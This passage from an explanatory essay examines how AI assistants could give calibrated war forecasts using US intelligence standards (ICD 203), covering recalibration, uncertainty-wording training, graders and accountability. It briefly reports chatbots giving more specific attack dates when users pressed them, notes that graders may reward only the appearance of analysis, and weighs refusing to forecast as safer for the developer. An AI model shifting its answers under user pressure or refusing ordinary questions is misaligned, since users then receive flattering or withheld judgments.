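ODNI allows this, since analysts should apply the standards in a way that suits a report's purpose, sources, timeline and readers. The short version breaks one rule by leaving out the official term "unlikely", but Mandel and Irwin's experiment suggests that a number works as well without the word. Leaving out the definition of an attack is a greater loss, because it would matter to someone who planned to bet on the answer, though it hardly matters to someone who is merely curious.

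If the user asks again two weeks later, the answer should mention any change in the estimate and the reason for it, as ODNI asks of recurring reports. An assistant could write, "On November 10 I said 25%. I now say 35%, because the talks broke up after an hour." To do this, the assistant needs a record of its earlier answer. Without one, the user couldn't tell whether a second answer of 35% reflected news from the border or only random variation in the model's output.

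### Where could the 25% come from?

An estimate like "about 25%" is useful only if the assistant has a sound way of producing it. In the example, the assistant based the estimate on eight past cases that it selected itself and may have chosen poorly. Developers can improve on this in several ways.

One is to ask the model the same question many times in separate runs and average the answers. This removes random variation but leaves any error that the runs have in common. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's typical error has two independent parts: 12 percentage points that every run shares, because they all use the same training and the same news, and 5 points that vary from run to run. The typical error is then

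one run: √(12² + 5²) = 13.0 points  
average of ten runs: √(12² + 5²/10) ≈ 12.1 points

Ten times as much computing has reduced the error by less than one point. The spread of the answers would also be misleading. If most runs fell between 20% and 30%, the assistant might report that as its range, although the error that the runs share is much larger.

The runs also need to be separate. Asking for five estimates in one reply is cheaper, but Jhang notes that such estimates depend on one another. Asking for weights as well made the answers worse in Jhang's tests. The request itself seems to have caused this, since taking a weighted instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 percentage points. Having the model work through the arithmetic brought its error close to the minimum, but those problems supplied all the necessary figures, which questions about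 war rarely do.

Another method is to recalibrate the model on past questions. Suppose a model gave probabilities near 35% on 100 independent questions and the event happened on 25 of them. The assistant should then say 25% when the model's estimate is 35%. Even with 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 4.3 points, so the true rate of such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

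Most developers would not have 100 suitable questions for every probability, so they may fit one curve to all the forecasts instead. A simple version multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a constant. If the model is overconfident and the best constant is 0.7, a forecast of 90% becomes 82%. The same correction more than doubles a 5% forecast of war, to 11%. If most of the past forecasts were near the middle of the scale, the developer would have little evidence that the correction was right for such small probabilities.

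The past questions must also resemble the new one. A model that is overconfident about elections and share prices may be underconfident about invasions. The questions should have closed after the model's training data ends, or that data may contain the answers. Each new model needs its own correction, and developers now replace models every few months. Recalibration can't make an uninformative forecast informative, as Nemkova and Indukuri's results on escalation showed.

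A developer can also train a model to use words that match its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* tests this on three small open models. For each of several thousand factual questions, the researchers collected ten answers from the model and measured what share of the others agreed with each one. They converted that share into a phrase such as "likely", had another model work the phrase into the answer, and trained the original model on the results. In a simpler version, they added a sentence such as "It is likely" to the end of the answer.

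The table gives the faithfulness scores, where 1 is best and 0.5 means that the wording is uninformative.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training helped far more than asking the models to hedge. Generating the training data took only 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on a single processor. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

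The judge scored the wording with the same kind of scale that had determined the phrases in the training data. The scores therefore show that the models learned the scale, but not whether readers would understand the wording. The scale would also be a poor choice for forecasts of war, because it calls anything above 90% "certain". A developer could use the ICD 203 bands instead.

The harder problem is that all the questions were short and factual. How often a model answers "no" when asked repeatedly whether an attack will happen doesn't show what probability it assigns to one. To adapt the method, a developer could ask the model for a probability ten times on each forecasting question, then train it to use the word that fits the average. The words would then match the model's estimates, but those estimates could still be wrong.

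Finally, the assistant can cite somebody else's forecast. In the Varnia example, it could add, "Traders put the chance of a ground invasion at 15%. My figure is higher because I also count air and missile strikes." ODNI likewise wants readers to know about significant disagreements between agencies. The user can check an outside figure, and it may come from a forecaster with a better record than the assistant's.

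When the assistant cites an outside forecast, it must explain what that forecast counts, or the user will think that 15% and 25% contradict each other. A market's price may mean little if there are few traders, and many conflicts have no market at all. If the assistant saw the price before making its own estimate, the two figures aren't independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

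### Grading the answers

Besides guiding wording, ICD 203 requires each agency to review its reports against the standards and use the results to improve its analysts' training. A developer that copied the scale but not the reviews could not tell whether its model followed the scale.

Developers already have tools for this kind of checking. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. A similar set of tests for ICD 203 could ask a model several hundred questions about conflicts and grade the answers. Ordinary software could check whether each answer has an end date, whether the probability matches the likelihood term beside it, and whether a confidence level and a likelihood appear in the same sentence.

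The remaining standards require judgment. Another language model could grade answers on some of them, and there is limited evidence that this works for wording. When GPT-5 rated how decisive 100 of the answers in the hedging study sounded, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a person's. But those answers were mostly single statements, and it is harder to judge whether an assistant has found the right alternative explanation for a build-up. When people graded intelligence reports, it took several graders' combined scores to get reasonably consistent results. Averaging the scores from three copies of one model might help less, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

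A developer could test whether a grader rewards the appearance of good analysis by replacing the reasons in an answer with reasons from an answer about another war. If the grade stays the same, the grader is probably checking only that the answer contains some reasons. The developer should also score the forecasts separately once the outcomes are known, because a well-organized answer can still give an inaccurate probability.

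### Should an assistant answer like an analyst?

The public has never learned this vocabulary, but experienced readers of intelligence also disagree about what the words mean. Under its accuracy standard, ODNI expects analysts to make sure that readers receive the message they meant to send. That is a reason for an assistant to write "about 25%" or "one in four" and avoid terms that people have to look up. Some users will still misunderstand, and the assistant can rephrase the forecast when their replies show it.

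An assistant can also take follow-up questions, unlike a printed report, so its first answer can leave a lot out. Someone who plans to spend a week in Lesk from November 15 can ask about those dates. If the risk is the same every day, a 25% chance by January 31 is about 2% in any one week, though the risk may be lower while both sides wait for the talks. But few users would think to ask whether a missile strike counts as an attack, so the definition is worth including whenever much depends on the answer.

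Users can also push for the answer they want by asking follow-up questions. The four chatbots that The Jerusalem Post questioned gave more specific dates when pressed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on the user's phrasing, and ODNI bars analysts from shaping their judgments to suit an audience. If a user asks for the third time, the forecast should still be 25% unless there is news.

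Accountability is harder to transfer to AI assistants. In the US system, an ombuds handles complaints about bias and political pressure, and Congress receives findings from the reviews. An assistant's users have no comparable place to complain. A developer could publish its models' forecasts alongside the outcomes, preferably scored by someone outside the company, so that the public could see how often events given a 25% chance had happened. That would make the company answerable for its models' overall accuracy, but it would do little for a family that stayed in a city because of one bad answer.

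Readers are also likely to skip the caveats. Extra paragraphs of qualifications could even raise their trust in the forecast, as long explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. It is safer to put the main weakness next to the number, as in "about 25%, based on only eight earlier cases". Anyone who copies the forecast will then probably copy the weakness too.

Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that the surest way to predict where people will be is to put them there, and worries about accurate forecasts from systems that very powerful companies control. A forecast of war could do harm without any bad intent. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a widely read forecast adds half a point to the risk, because both armies become more nervous. A published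 forecast of 20% would then be perfectly calibrated:

10% + (½ × 20%) = 20%

Yet the forecast would cause half the danger, and calibration tests would not detect this. The numbers are invented, and a warning could just as easily prevent a war by prompting mediators to act. A single private answer is unlikely to have either effect. The concern is greater when an assistant gives millions of people the same figure, and greater still if it names a day when they might all try to withdraw money or leave.

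Harford also argues that working out a forecast is often as valuable as the forecast itself, because it makes people think carefully about what could happen. Someone who gets only "25%" misses that benefit. The alternative explanation and the indicators restore a little of it by giving the user what they need to disagree.

If an assistant refuses to forecast a war, the user still has to decide whether to fly to Lesk and may rely on a rumor instead. Refusing may be safer for the developer, who can't be embarrassed by a forecast the assistant never made. But ODNI's rule against avoiding difficult judgments favors answering, and OpenAI's 2025 ranking put a hedged right answer above no answer. A partial refusal is often best, where the assistant declines to name the day of an attack but gives the chance of one by the end of January. If it found no recent reports and no comparable cases, it should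 say so before giving any number.

Mandel and Tetlock raise the last objection, that the agencies adopted their standards without much evidence that the standards work. An assistant that followed them would have the same problem, but its developer could test them much more easily than an agency could. The developer could randomly assign consenting users to see either the long or the short answer about a conflict, then ask both groups how likely they think an attack is, what would count as one and what they would do. An agency has few readers for each report, and they are busy, while the developer of a popular assistant could collect thousands of replies in a day.
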